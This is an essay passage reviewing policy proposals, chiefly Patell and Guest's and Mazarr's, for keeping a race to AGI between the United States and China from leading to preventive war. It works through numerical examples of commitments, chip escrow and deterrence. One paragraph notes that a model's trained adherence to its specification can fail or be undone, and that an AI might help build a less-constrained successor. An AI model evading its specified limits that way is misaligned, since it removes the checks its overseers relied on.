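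Governments often show sincerity by making a sacrifice, but Patell and Guest explain why an upfront sacrifice would fail here. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to a restrained government. An aggressive government gains the same 10, plus another 100 from dominating its rivals later. It would make any sacrifice that the restrained government would make, so a rival couldn't use the sacrifice to tell which kind of government it faces.

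A large enough penalty for breaking the promise works better. Public anger at home probably wouldn't be enough, since voters might not punish a president for dominating an adversary. Patell and Guest suggest placing something valuable in escrow, for instance by keeping many American AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. If an aggressive government would gain 100 by breaking its promise but lose chips worth 150, it would end up 50 worse off.

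The penalty would have to keep its value as AI made the country richer, and the United States would have to be unable to retake the chips by force. It might have to attack both its rival and the host at once, which would at least be harder than attacking the rival alone. Patell and Guest concede that Washington is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

They also consider making aggression technically impossible. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document that defines how an AI system should behave, and train their models to follow it. But the training sometimes fails, and anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can easily undo it. China would also need to know that there were no secret models without these limits. Even an AI that always followed its specification might invent something for peaceful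 purposes that the military later turned into a weapon, or help build a successor with fewer limits.

Changes in law would be easier to make, but they could fail to cover the attack that rivals fear. A bill in Congress in 2014 would have required consultation before any combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A disarming attack by AI weapons might involve no soldiers and finish within hours. Patell and Guest propose broader rules and more congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes. They acknowledge that special rules for AI weapons might suggest to rivals that such weapons were coming.

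The task is easier if the rival is uncertain. Suppose China thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, an 80 percent chance that the United States will get it. In the worked example, waiting is then China's better choice if American restraint convinces it that the chance of the United States using the advantage is below about 37 percent. If China were certain that the United States would get the advantage, that estimate would have to fall below 24 percent. Patell and Guest hope that several weak measures together could lower the estimate enough, with regular diplomacy to show that American intentions had not changed.

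Patell and Guest's proposal mainly reassures the country that is behind. It doesn't address the kind of attack that Burdette and Demelash consider relatively more likely, in which a United States with a monopoly on AGI might bomb a Chinese laboratory that was about to catch up. If the attack didn't threaten China's survival, it wouldn't break a promise of restraint as Patell and Guest define it.

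### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

A formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects would cover that case. Mazarr includes one in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign projects, keep investing so that it never fell far behind, and, most importantly in Mazarr's view, prepare its society to withstand AI-related attacks and accidents.

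Because the strategy has several parts, none has to succeed completely. In the worked example, suppose resilience lowers an attack's chance of success from 50 to 40 percent, reassurance and continued investment lower the feared chance of dominance from 50 to 35 percent, and better ways to identify and punish attackers raise the risk of nuclear retaliation from 10 to 13 percent. An attack would then prevent losses of 140 and cause losses of 150, so these three modest changes would be enough to make waiting slightly better.

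Mazarr is optimistic partly because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. No single breakthrough would then give one country absolute power, and its rivals would have time to adapt. If he is right, the danger of preventive war is low even without his strategy. Sudden progress would make the strategy more necessary but harder to sustain. Investment might not prevent a large gap, and a government that feared permanent defeat would have a strong reason to break its promise not to attack.

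Mazarr and Mueller co-wrote the critique of MAIM, and both work at RAND, as Burdette and Demelash do. Their agreement that preventive war is unlikely and that resilience is better than sabotage therefore shouldn't count as several independent judgments. Hendrycks and Khoja have their own stake in the argument, since Hendrycks helped invent MAIM.

Governments can't adopt all of these proposals at once. Mueller points out that a country cannot make its AI projects as safe as possible from attack while leaving them vulnerable to reassure its rivals. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's fear but also give it better means of attack. He is more confident about measures that help without threatening anyone, such as learning to trace covert cyber attacks to their source. This would make governments less likely to retaliate against the wrong country and make those planning sabotage less confident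 of escaping blame.
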